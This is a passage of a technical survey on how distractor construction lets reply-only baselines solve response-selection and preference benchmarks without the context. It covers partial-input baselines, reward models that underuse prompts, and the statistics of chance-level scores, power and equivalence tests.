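Both methods keep much of the subject (similarity scores of 0.207 and 0.212), but both can leave signs of how the replies were made. GPT-2 often wrote ungrammatical text, so Gupta and colleagues produced up to four versions by mask-and-fill and kept the most fluent. Some of their published samples are still ungrammatical, such as one that begins "We will go to, and to meet some of the children". They list poor language as a typical fault of generated replies and found none of it among the wrong replies that people wrote for DailyDialog++.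 If a benchmark includes such text, a candidate-only model could reject much of it on grammar alone, as could any language model that scores sentence probability.

A model must learn more from these distractors than how to spot broken grammar. Training BERT on mask-and-fill text as well as random messages raised its accuracy on the human-written distractors from 77.82% to 87.45%, and the keyword-guided method with related words raised it to 87.02%. Human-written distractors are grammatical, so the improvement must come from something else that they share with the generated ones. The model may have learned more about what makes a reply fit, or it may have become less likely to choose replies that contain copied words.

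Lee and colleagues used GPT-3 to write wrong replies. Each prompt contained two example conversations, each with five wrong replies that people wrote for DailyDialog++, followed by a new conversation and an instruction to write five irrelevant replies containing its keywords. This cost about three cents per conversation, a tenth of the cost of having people write them. BERT trained with these replies picked the right one of six in 93.7% of items with human-written wrong replies. On the same items, it scored 95.4% after training with human-written wrong replies and 67.4% after training with random ones. When the prompt examples came from only nine conversations, the score was still 93.8%.

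GPT-3 probably copies the human writers' habits as well as their method. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between the length of its replies and the length of the examples in the prompt. The human-written examples are several words longer than the right replies, so the generated replies may be longer too. If so, the high score on human-written distractors comes partly from an artifact shared by the training and test data. Nobody has checked this with a reply-only model either.

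Automatically generated distractors are also more likely than human-written ones to be acceptable replies. Nine annotators judged 500 distractors from each source and rated 1.4% of the human-written ones, 2.4% of the mask-and-fill ones and 4.2% of the GPT-3 ones as good replies. They put 47.4% of the human-written distractors in the same class as random messages, so writers asked for a tempting wrong reply failed about half the time.

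Having one model write both the right and wrong replies does not solve the style problem. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write both kinds of reply for two other dialogue collections, and human annotators found over 98% of a sample of 1,200 replies suitable. In one conversation, a speaker calls *Black Panther* one of the best films of 2018. GPT-4's right reply agrees that it stood out that year, and its wrong one praises a pizza eaten in 2018 at a small Italian restaurant. Using a single author removes differences in vocabulary and grammar between writers, but the instructions for right and wrong replies still ask for different kinds of sentence. In the Story Cloze test, that difference was enough to reveal the answers even though one person had written both endings.

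### Distractors from a search engine

Retrieved distractors seem to combine the advantages of the other sources. They are genuine messages, without a writer's tricks or broken grammar, and the search engine picks them because they match the conversation. Whether a candidate-only model can still identify the right reply depends on where that reply comes from. If people wrote the right reply and a search engine chose the rest, the two groups were selected in different ways. A search for distinctive words will rarely return "I don't know" or "Sounds good", so a model can learn that such replies are usually right. If the right reply also comes from the search and people only label the results, as in the Douban test set that Wu and colleagues built, that particular difference disappears.

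However, retrieval brings in many more acceptable replies. Han and colleagues retrieved the ten messages closest to each conversation, and three annotators judged that an average of 4.4 of them made sense. By these counts, a random choice would be sensible about 44% of the time, but the Korean BERT trained on random distractors put a sensible reply first in only 36.2% of these items. It had learned to prefer close matches, and when all the candidates are close matches, the closest is often a repetition.

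Search engines sometimes retrieve a conversation's own messages as distractors. For a conversation about a failed job interview, the first distractor that Lee and colleagues retrieved was one of its messages. Gupta and colleagues deliberately inserted such a message to make an adversarial test from Persona-Chat, which has no human-written distractors, and Lee and colleagues did the same. In Lee and colleagues' test, the score of a model trained on random distractors fell from 81.5% to 31.6%. The repeated message misleads any scorer that prefers high similarity, but a system can discard every candidate that appears word for word in the conversation. It then faces only random distractors, one fewer than in the ordinary test.

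Another approach is to search for messages that resemble the right reply instead of the conversation. Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022) made some of their training data this way in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, accepting messages whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.95 with the right reply. This can make the right reply more similar to the distractors than they are to each other, so a candidate-similarity scorer would pick it out. For example, if three distractors each have a similarity of 0.8 to the right reply and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is only about 0.64.

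The choice of wrong replies matters for tests as well as for training data. Sato and colleagues remove false candidates that are unrelated to the right reply and those that would be acceptable answers. The first filter makes topic less useful as a clue to the right reply, but it could also make the right reply the candidate most similar to the others.

### Replies from working systems

In practice, a chatbot has to avoid the wrong replies that its own components produce. Hedayatnia and colleagues collected such replies from a voice assistant that took part in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational systems. For each turn, fixed templates and several language models based on GPT-2 produced candidate replies, and annotators marked every candidate that suited the conversation. The test data had 5.4 candidates per turn, and about a third of all candidates were suitable.

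They trained the same BERT model on different distractors and tested it on these real proposals. The first five rows use one right reply per turn, and the last row uses all the suitable replies.

| Distractors in training | R@1 on real proposals (%) |
|---|---|
| Random, from other conversations | 48.8 |
| Random, half of them from the same conversation | 50.6 |
| Mask-and-fill | 53.2 |
| Retrieved for likeness to the right reply | 53.3 |
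| Real proposals that annotators rejected | 62.8 |
| Real proposals, with all suitable replies | 65.9 |

Training on program-generated adversarial distractors helped a little, and training on real ones helped about twice as much again. Hedayatnia and colleagues attribute this to the match between training and test data. In their examples, the model trained on random distractors picks a reply asking for the user's favourite artist just after the user has named a favourite band. Training on random distractors doesn't teach it to avoid this error.

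The match may also let a model learn to recognise which component wrote a reply and ignore the conversation. Each component has its own style, and some are probably right more often than others. For example, the templates for films might usually be suitable and the smallest language model's replies usually not. Relying on this would be reasonable in a deployed system, but in a benchmark it is an artifact, and a candidate-only model trained on the proposals would expose it. Hedayatnia and colleagues report no such baseline, and outsiders cannot run one because the data came from private conversations and could not be released.

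Human-written distractors may not be the best stand-in for real errors. Gupta and colleagues compared models' scores with 1,500 human ratings of replies, most of which came from dialogue systems. The model trained on human-written distractors had a correlation of 0.348 with the ratings, and the one trained on keyword-guided text had 0.382. The difference is small, but a benchmark with human-written distractors would have ranked the two models the other way round, because the first was better at rejecting those distractors. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to invent the kinds of mistake that machines make, such as answering from the wrong speaker's point of view.

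For each source of distractors, the table lists the shortcut it tends to create and the simplest baseline that should detect it. Only some of these pairings are based on measurements in dialogue data.

| Source of distractors | Shortcut it tends to open | Baseline that finds it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages from the pool of right replies | Only the right reply is on the subject | Context similarity, highest | Measured on Ubuntu and Persona-Chat |
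| Random messages from a list without repeats | Stock phrases are usually right | Trained candidate-only model | Inferred from the sampling method |
| Messages copied from the conversation | The distractor is an exact repetition | Exact-match check, then context similarity | Inferred from the construction |
| Search with the conversation as the query | Generic or less similar replies are right | Trained candidate-only model; context similarity, lowest | Inferred from the search method |
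| Search with the right reply as the query | The right reply is the centre of a cluster | Candidate similarity, highest | Inferred from the geometry |
| Human writers | Length, wording and plausibility differ | Trained candidate-only model | Measured on MuTual by deleting the context; suspected in DailyDialog++ |
| Language model filling blanks | Wrong replies contain broken or odd phrases | Trained candidate-only model | Inferred from samples |
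| Language model writing whole replies | Wrong replies share phrases, length or style | Trained candidate-only model | Measured in language inference and exam questions, not in dialogue |
| Proposals from working systems | Some components are right more often | Trained candidate-only model | Inferred from the mix of components |

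## What does a score above chance establish?

A candidate-only score well above chance shows that a system can answer some of the benchmark's items without the context. It doesn't show that a particular full-input model answers them that way, or that the benchmark is worthless. On MuTual, for example, RoBERTa picked the right reply 47.7% of the time with the conversations deleted, so the replies alone reveal a good deal about which one is correct. But this figure doesn't show how RoBERTa chooses when it can read the conversation, and a system that follows conversations perfectly could still score 100% on the same test.

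### "Can ignore" and "does ignore"

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) starts from a thought experiment. A person learning a task from examples with the context removed can learn only the cues that give away the answer, but someone learning from the complete examples may still learn to do the task properly.

To see which of these a model does, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once with the premises and once without. It scored 91% with them and 70% without, so on at least 21% of the items the full-input model was right and the other was wrong. The full-input model was also usually more confident in the right label. The premise therefore helps, but these results don't show what the model does when the premise points to one label and a give-away in the hypothesis points to another.

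Srikanth and Rudinger therefore built 600 items in which the two disagree, half from SNLI and half from δ-SNLI. Each δ-SNLI item adds a sentence to a premise and hypothesis, and the task is to judge whether it makes the hypothesis more likely (a "strengthener") or less likely (a "weakener"). If the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, "He is browsing a menu" is a weakener. The partial-input model for δ-SNLI saw only the added sentence and scored 65%, compared with 82% for the full-input model.

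The two researchers started from test items that either the partial-input RoBERTa or a full-input bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain a give-away. One of them rewrote the context so that a different label became correct. In one SNLI item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The new premise has the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which entails it. The other researcher labelled the edited items without seeing the old or the intended label, and agreement was substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

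The full-input RoBERTa then labelled the edited items without any further training:

| Dataset | Original label | New label | Items | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | entailment | neutral | 50 | 76 |
| SNLI | entailment | contradiction | 50 | 76 |
| SNLI | neutral | entailment | 50 | 42 |
| SNLI | neutral | contradiction | 50 | 78 |
| SNLI | contradiction | entailment | 50 | 90 |
| SNLI | contradiction | neutral | 50 | 78 |
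| δ-SNLI | weakener | strengthener | 150 | 76 |
| δ-SNLI | strengthener | weakener | 150 | 75 |

A model that ignored the context could not produce these scores. Its input would be the same before and after the edit, so it would get wrong every item it had previously got right. The bag-of-words model scored 16% on the SNLI items and 24.3% on the δ-SNLI items. Those scores are low partly because the chosen items were ones it had often got right before the edit.

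RoBERTa was right on 75–90% of the items in seven of the eight groups, but on only 42% (21 of 50) of the neutral items that became entailments. This conflicts with the paper's summary that the model was consistently above 70%. With 50 items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%, which includes the 33% expected from guessing. Entailment may be harder to predict because one detail that the new premise fails to confirm makes the hypothesis neutral again. Words typical of neutral hypotheses, such as "tall", may also have biased the model towards the old label. Srikanth and Rudinger also found a small cluster of δ-SNLI items on which the model stayed confident in the old answer, which they attribute to strong artifacts.

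They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". A high score means that a full-input model might be ignoring the context, but finding out whether it does requires a further test.

The same test would work in response selection. Suppose Nina's candidates include "You'll have to take a taxi, then" and "Just catch the last bus." The taxi reply is right if Omar writes that the last bus is at half past eight, and the bus reply is right if he writes half past ten instead. A candidate-only model must choose the same reply both times, so it can't get more than one of the two items right, whatever it has learned about the wording of right replies. A full-input model that regularly gets both right must be using the conversation.

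### Guessing the missing question

A large language model might also do well without the context because it can work out what the context probably was. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, looked for this in the reasoning models write before answering. They gave 12 language models 1,000 items each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question text, and with and without written reasoning.

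All 12 models scored above chance when given only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where most questions have four options. Reasoning improved the options-only score in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. With the questions included, reasoning helped in 25 combinations according to the results section, or 27 according to the introduction. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's options-only accuracy only slightly.

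On ARC and MMLU, the models did far better with the question than without it, so they were not relying on the options alone. On SuperGPQA, when GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered without reasoning, they scored nearly as well from the options alone as with the question. Their full-input scores may therefore come largely from the options. Reasoning widened the gap, which suggests that the models could use the question but did not use it fully when they had to answer at once.

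Balepur and colleagues then sorted 180 pieces of options-only reasoning on ARC by strategy, taking both right and wrong answers from three models. Some strategies were plainly shortcuts, as when a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, the models used knowledge by recalling facts, ruling out false options (rabbits don't eat mice), noticing what several options had in common, or guessing the question and answering it. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

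They argue that success from the options alone is therefore partly skill. A student with partial knowledge also rules out false options and guesses what the examiner wants, and the questions are meant to draw on these abilities.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, which Balepur and colleagues could not rule out, although no guessed question matched the original word for word. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning passed three checks (for example, GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time), but a model could still write a consistent justification for a choice it made some other way. Finally, options that reveal the question probably also reveal the answer, so the 83% doesn't show that guessing the question caused the success.

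Even if the argument is right, a response-selection benchmark is meant to test a different skill, following a conversation. A good model could guess from Omar's reply about the taxi and the key alone that somebody is landing late and needs to get to Omar's flat. That guess takes knowledge of the world, but the model would get the mark without reading anything from Nina. BenchMarker's rule of not flagging such items is defensible for a science exam but too lenient for a test of whether a system uses the context.

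The cause of the leak also matters when repairing an item. In one ARC question about how best to demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model chose the glass bottle and got the item wrong.

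### Replies that are worse in any context

Unlike a hypothesis in natural language inference, a reply can be bad in almost any context, for example because it is rude, garbled or false. A candidate-only model that learns to reject such replies has learned something true about what makes a reply bad.

The clearest cases come from preference pairs, in which people choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. Each pair is a response-selection item with two candidates, so chance is 50%, but the label marks the better reply instead of the message that really came next. Developers use these pairs to train reward models, which score each reply, and then train chatbots to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the two scores into a probability with the same formula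 as a separate scorer, except that each score depends on the prompt as well as the reply. Removing the prompt gives a candidate-only baseline.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how well the replies alone, without the prompt, predict which reply is preferred in seven preference datasets. They converted each reply into an embedding, subtracted one embedding from the other, and used a small neural network to re-express the difference as a handful of readable features, such as "uses emojis". A logistic regression on those features predicted the preferred reply with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A reward model fine-tuned from a three-billion-parameter language model reached 0.766, so the reply features achieved about two thirds of its improvement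 over guessing.

Adding the prompt to the embeddings didn't improve the predictions. Movva and colleagues suggest that replies often imply the prompt. For instance, a reply that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" reveals the destination and the budget. They had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where the prompt probably matters most. Since the reward model was a different and more heavily trained system, its lead over the regression doesn't measure how much the prompt contributes.

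The features themselves are a mixture of fair and unfair cues. The following percentages are changes in a reply's chance of winning, with length held constant:

- On the comparison site LMArena, replies that claimed to be able to generate images when the chatbot couldn't lost slightly more often (−3%). That is a false statement in any conversation, so marking it down is fair.
- Also on LMArena, Markdown formatting such as headings and lists raised the chance of winning by 19%. Whether this is quality or decoration depends on the reader and the request.
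- In a dataset called Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability lost much more often (−34%). Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation. The prompts simply weren't about sustainability.

A reward model that learned the last pattern would also mark down a reply about sustainability when the user had asked about that topic. So a cue can predict the label well within a dataset and still be wrong as a general rule about replies. The score alone can't show what a candidate-only signal is or whether it would hold in other conversations, so someone has to identify the signal and consider whether it would.

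If a language model wrote the distractors for a response-selection benchmark and some are ungrammatical, a system is right to reject them. A deployed chatbot that chooses among its own drafts also needs to reject ungrammatical ones. But an item whose distractors are all ungrammatical doesn't test whether the system followed the conversation.

### Is length a fair cue?

Length is the easiest reply-only signal to measure, and recent results for it range from almost useless to nearly perfect. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, controlled through the prompt, and practising lawyers then compared pairs of answers. Always picking the longer answer matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs, while the lawyers' choices matched it in 66.9%.

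The lawyers therefore chose the longer answer only about two times in three, although always choosing it would have given them an almost perfect score. This is the same difference between "can ignore" and "does ignore", now with human judges. Better legal work may need more words, so the length rule might partly track quality. Nobody can separate length from quality in these data, because almost no pair has a shorter answer that was meant to be better.

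Length helps much less when the labels come from people's preferences instead of from a prompt. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any text feature, after adjusting for the prompt, the model that wrote the reply and the reply's position. The model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding every text feature raised this only to 25.6%. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that neither length nor similarity alone separated the preferred replies from the rejected ones in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness.

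A preference for length also does not always mean a preference for quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, but no better on the measures that matter for patient safety. Overall preference was negatively associated with those measures. A reply-only model trained on these comparisons could predict people's choices better than chance by using length, but it would learn to favor longer clinical advice rather than safer advice.

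A length rule that beats chance by a wide margin could reflect how the dataset was built, a habit of the raters, or a real need for longer replies. Telling these apart requires pairs in which the shorter reply is better.

### Do reward models use the prompt?

Reward models are a good test of whether models that can ignore the prompt actually do. Researchers have both removed and swapped the prompts given to reward models that were trained with prompts, and the results conflict.

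In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why a reward model might never learn to use the prompt. Almost every prompt in a preference dataset comes with its own pair of replies. Training only requires the preferred reply in each pair to score higher, and a model can do this by learning which replies look better, without using the prompts. In QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model, the gap between the two replies' scores changed little when the researchers replaced the prompt with a random one from the same dataset.

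Giving the same verdict after the prompt is replaced with a random one is strong evidence of reliance on the replies, but it may not indicate a shortcut. Both replies are irrelevant to a random prompt, so only their general quality is left to distinguish them. A person asked which was better might well choose the same one as before.

Mao and colleagues ran a harder test, which gives clearer evidence that a model ignored the context, at least in large part. They took pairs from a Reddit-based dataset and added a copy of each with the labels reversed. The copy's prompt ended with an instruction to be as short or as long as possible, whichever made the reversed label correct. The same two replies therefore had opposite labels depending on the prompt, much like Srikanth and Rudinger's edited items. A one-billion-parameter reward model trained on this mixture in the ordinary way favoured the replies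 that people had originally rejected, whatever the prompt. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a test of choosing between a good and a bad reply, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original pairs. However, the model was very small, and its score was close to guessing even when it was trained only on the original pairs.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that estimate whether a solution to a math problem is correct. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. They repeated the selection with the question removed from the reward model's input, and again with the question replaced by one from another problem. The table gives the average share of selected solutions that were correct on four sets of problems for two reward models, one trained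 to judge final results and the other to judge each step.

| Input to the reward model | Result-judging model (%) | Step-judging model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution, no selection) | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Solutions with the right question | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solutions without the question | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Solutions with the wrong question | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the result-judging model kept 71% of its gain over a single solution, and the step-judging model kept 77%. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent. But giving the models the wrong question eliminated the gain. A model that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions whichever question it was given, so these reward models do use the question when there is one. They can also keep most of their gain without it, perhaps because a solution usually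 repeats the problem's numbers and goal.

Deleting the context therefore measures something different from replacing it. An auditor who only deleted the question would have concluded that it hardly mattered. The MuTual result also comes from deletion, so it doesn't show whether the wrong conversation would have misled RoBERTa.

Some reward models also do well on items designed to require the prompt. RewardBench 2 has a "Focus" section in which each item offers one good reply and three that miss the point, so chance is 25%. Malik and colleagues produced the bad replies by having a language model alter the prompt slightly and collecting answers to the altered version. These replies should therefore read well on their own and fail only as answers to the original prompt. The best reward model in their published ranking scored 98.4% on this section. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a larger relative of the model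 whose scores barely changed in Mao's experiment, scored 95.4%. These scores would be more convincing with a reply-only baseline, since the altered prompts may have affected the style of the bad replies.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows, for surface cues, that whether a model uses a shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. The researchers point out that a longer winning reply does no harm if the reward model would still prefer it with the padding removed. Their method edits the winning reply by fixed rules to neutralise its length, formatting or tone, measures how much the gap between the two replies' scores changes, and gives pairs with large changes less weight in training. When they measured this change only once, before training, the finished four-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, compared with 69.0% for ordinary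 training. When they kept remeasuring during training, it scored 73.1%. The pairs that encourage a shortcut were apparently not a fixed subset that could be identified from the data beforehand.

### What a leak costs a benchmark

A leak does most damage to the claim that a benchmark score measures the use of context, since a system can get part of the score without using any. If a system scored 90% on MuTual, at least 42% of all items would be ones that it got right and RoBERTa's reply-only baseline of 47.7% got wrong. Some of those correct answers could still come from cues in the replies that RoBERTa failed to find, but the score would be hard to explain by the replies alone. A score of 50% would be almost no evidence that a system can follow conversations, although it is twice the score expected from random guessing.

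A leak biases a comparison between systems or methods when one of them can use it more than the others. Yang and colleagues found that lawyers who compared two answers directly recovered the intended quality order in 66.9% of cases, while scores based on a checklist of criteria recovered it in 54.2%. The intended order was almost the same as the order of length, so the direct comparisons may have done better partly because they are more sensitive to length. The lawyers' 1,530 choices are still a record of what experts prefer, and researchers can use them for questions that don't depend on the intended order.

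## How close to chance is close enough?

Few baselines score exactly 1/k. When word matching scored 27.9% on MuTual, where chance is 25%, Cui and colleagues concluded that the conversations gave no obvious statistical clue to the right reply. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how far random guessing can stray from 25% by luck, and on how large a leak would matter.

A guesser who is right with probability p on each of n items scores p on average, with a standard error of

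√( p(1 − p) / n ), where p = 1/k

MuTual's test set has 886 items with four candidates each, so the standard error of a random guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 886), or about 1.45 percentage points. About 95% of guessers score within 1.96 standard errors of the 25% average, or between 22.1% and 27.9%. The word-matching score is at the edge of this range.

An exact binomial test gives a borderline result for 247 correct answers out of 886. The test, which *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) uses to compare a program's choices with random ones, adds up the probabilities of every result at least as good as the observed one. A guesser would get 247 or more items right about 2.7% of the time. Doubling this to allow for equally unusual low scores gives about 5.5%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

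Word matching scored 27.6% on the development set, which is about the same size as the test set. Its combined score on the two sets is about 27.75% on roughly 1,770 items, which is 2.7 standard errors above chance. Luck alone would produce a score that high less than once in 200 tries, so MuTual probably has a slight similarity cue.

On a test of 200 items, the standard error is 3.1 points and guessers typically score between 19% and 31%. A baseline score of 30% would be consistent with guessing on that test, but on 886 items it would be more than three standard errors above chance.

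### How many items it takes to notice a leak

A score inside the guessing range doesn't rule out a leak in the benchmark, because the test may be too small to reveal one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them based that claim on a nonsignificant difference.

The chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size is its power. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain that researchers usually want at least 80%. Suppose a shortcut gives a baseline a true accuracy of p₁ = 30% where chance is p₀ = 25%. For 80% power at the 5% level, the test needs

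n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

or about 610 items. MuTual's 886 items would reveal such a leak about 92% of the time, but 200 items would do so only a little over a third of the time. Detecting a true 27.5% would take about 2,400 items.

Small tests also exaggerate the leaks they detect. With 200 items, a baseline whose true accuracy is 30% must score above 31% to be significant, so every significant result overstates the leak. Card and colleagues advise researchers to calculate power before the experiment, and warn against calculating it afterwards from the observed score.

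### Showing that a leak is small

No test can show that a baseline's advantage over guessing is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than some stated amount. Lakens traces the method to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. For a baseline, the auditor first fixes the largest tolerable excess over chance, then scores the baseline and checks that the upper confidence limit lies below the resulting ceiling. Only the upper side matters for this question, so a one-sided 5% limit is enough:

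upper limit = a + 1.645 √( a(1 − a) / n )

where a is the observed accuracy. Suppose the auditor will tolerate five points, which puts the ceiling at 30% for four candidates. A baseline that scores exactly 25% on 886 items has an upper limit of 27.4% and passes. With the same score on 200 items, the limit is just over 30%, so even a perfect chance score narrowly fails.

Word matching on MuTual's test set also fails, with an upper limit of 30.4%, although its accuracy is barely distinguishable from guessing. Lakens calls such a result undetermined, and Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends collecting more data. Adding the development set lowers the limit to 29.5%, so the cue is probably real but acceptably small under this tolerance.

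The auditor has to choose the tolerance before seeing the score, because afterwards they can always find one that the baseline passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls limits derived from the data "exclusion bounds", which rule out larger effects but don't establish equivalence. Few researchers declare a tolerance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found none with a numerical margin set in advance.

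### From a score to a share of items

A tolerance in accuracy points is hard to choose without knowing how many items the points represent. Suppose again that a shortcut solves a share s of the items and the baseline guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)/k, which gives

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Exam markers have long used an equivalent correction for guessing, S = R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace it to 1924. Dividing S by the number of items gives s.

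The joint version of RoBERTa, which compares the candidates with each other, scored 47.7% on MuTual without the conversations, so s, the share of items a shortcut solves, is (0.477 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 30%. With sampling error, the range is roughly 26% to 35%. For word matching, the upper limit on accuracy of 30.4% corresponds to s = 7%, so a near-chance score on 886 items is still compatible with a shortcut that solves about 60 of them.

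The formula assumes that the baseline either knows the answer or guesses among all the candidates. But as *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) points out, accuracy gives no credit for partial knowledge, such as ruling out some of the options. A baseline could also reach 47.7% without knowing any answers, by narrowing about 91% of the items to two candidates and guessing between them. The formula would still give 30%. It is therefore safest to read s as a lower bound on the share of items on which the baseline does better than guessing.

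Misleading cues also lower s. If a cue gives away the answer in 20% of the items and points to a wrong reply in another 10%, a baseline choosing among four candidates scores 37.5%, so s is only about 17%.

The formula can also convert the largest share of items that an auditor will let a shortcut solve into a ceiling on the baseline's score. The table sets that share at 5%. The last column adapts Singh's sample-size formula to a single score. It gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing when the baseline really is guessing, n ≈ 6.18 / (s²(k − 1)).

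| Candidates per item | Chance (%) | Ceiling (%) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 52.5 | 2,470 |
| 4 | 25 | 28.75 | 820 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.5 | 270 |

Tests with more candidates need fewer items because lucky guesses add less noise. These are minimum figures, and exact confidence limits need somewhat more items (about 340 with ten candidates). If a shortcut solved 2% of the items, the auditor would need nearly three times as many items to show that its share was below 5%. Word matching on MuTual fails this stricter 5% ceiling even with the development set included.

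### What distorts the comparison

**Trying several baselines.** If ten independent baselines are all guessing, there is a 22% chance that at least one will score above the guessing range. The best of the ten will average about 27.2% on 886 four-candidate items and 29.7% on 200. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity*, a study of brain recordings, made 14 comparisons, so it raised its threshold for beating chance from 167 correct out of 300 to 175. *AusClinBench* (2026) uses the Holm correction for its 378 comparisons between models. This method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on.

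To show that no baseline exceeds the ceiling, benchmark authors have to report all the baselines, though they may be tempted to report only the lowest-scoring one. Every upper limit has to lie below the ceiling. This test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because each extra baseline makes it harder to pass.

A random guesser's choices are independent, but a baseline follows a fixed rule, so it tends to repeat its successes and mistakes on similar items, such as those that share a conversation. These items provide less information about its accuracy than the same number of independent items would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which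 comes from English exams, it was only 10% larger.

MuTual averages only about 1.4 items per conversation, so its adjustment is probably also small. But widening the guessing range by just 10%, to 21.9–28.1%, would bring word matching's test score inside it.

**Unbalanced answer positions.** *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that one set of models scored below chance on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, at the rate expected from always answering "no". Always answering "yes" would therefore have beaten chance without reading anything. Shuffling answer positions removes systematic imbalance, but some imbalance will remain by chance. With 886 items and four positions, the most common position will hold the right reply about 26.7% of the time on average, rather than 25%. An auditor who picks the best constant answer after looking at the test set will therefore seem to find a small cue.

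If a benchmark accepts several replies per item, as in the data of Hedayatnia and colleagues, chance is the average share of candidates that are accepted, not 1/k. Because that share varies from item to item, a guesser's score follows what *FinExam-10K* (2026) identifies as a Poisson-binomial distribution, which has a slightly smaller spread than the binomial formula gives.

A different problem arises when a benchmark marks acceptable replies as wrong. Gupta and colleagues had three annotators check 500 supposedly wrong replies from each of five sources. They found 2 acceptable replies among the human-written ones, 5 among the random ones and 10 among those retrieved with BM25. Chance stays at 1/k, but a baseline that picks out sensible replies loses marks when it chooses one of these. This pushes its score towards chance and hides part of the leak.

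### Scores below chance

A score reliably below chance also reveals a pattern, because guessing can't reliably avoid the right answers. The Korean BERT that Han and colleagues tested chose the correct reply in only 39.4% of 2,220 pairs, ten standard errors below the expected 50%. An auditor looking for any pattern should therefore use a two-sided test and, as with similarity scorers, also run the baseline in reverse. The solvable-share formula gives a negative number for such scores, and a negative number can't be interpreted as a share.

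A model can score close to chance on R@1 and still show a pattern in its rankings. Cui and colleagues made a harder version of MuTual by replacing one candidate in each item with a stock reply. On this version, a fine-tuned GPT-2 had an R@1 of 22.6%, within the guessing range, but an R@2 of 61.1%, more than six standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. This could be because the model usually ranked the stock reply first. That reply is right in about a quarter of the items, so always choosing it gives an R@1 near chance. In the other items, the original right reply may often have come second. Checking R@2 as well as R@1 takes no extra computation.

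### Measuring chance with shuffled labels

For a trained baseline, 1/k can be the wrong reference point. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites Combrisson and Jerbi's finding that classifiers on small datasets can reach 70% accuracy on a two-way choice even when the labels contain no information.

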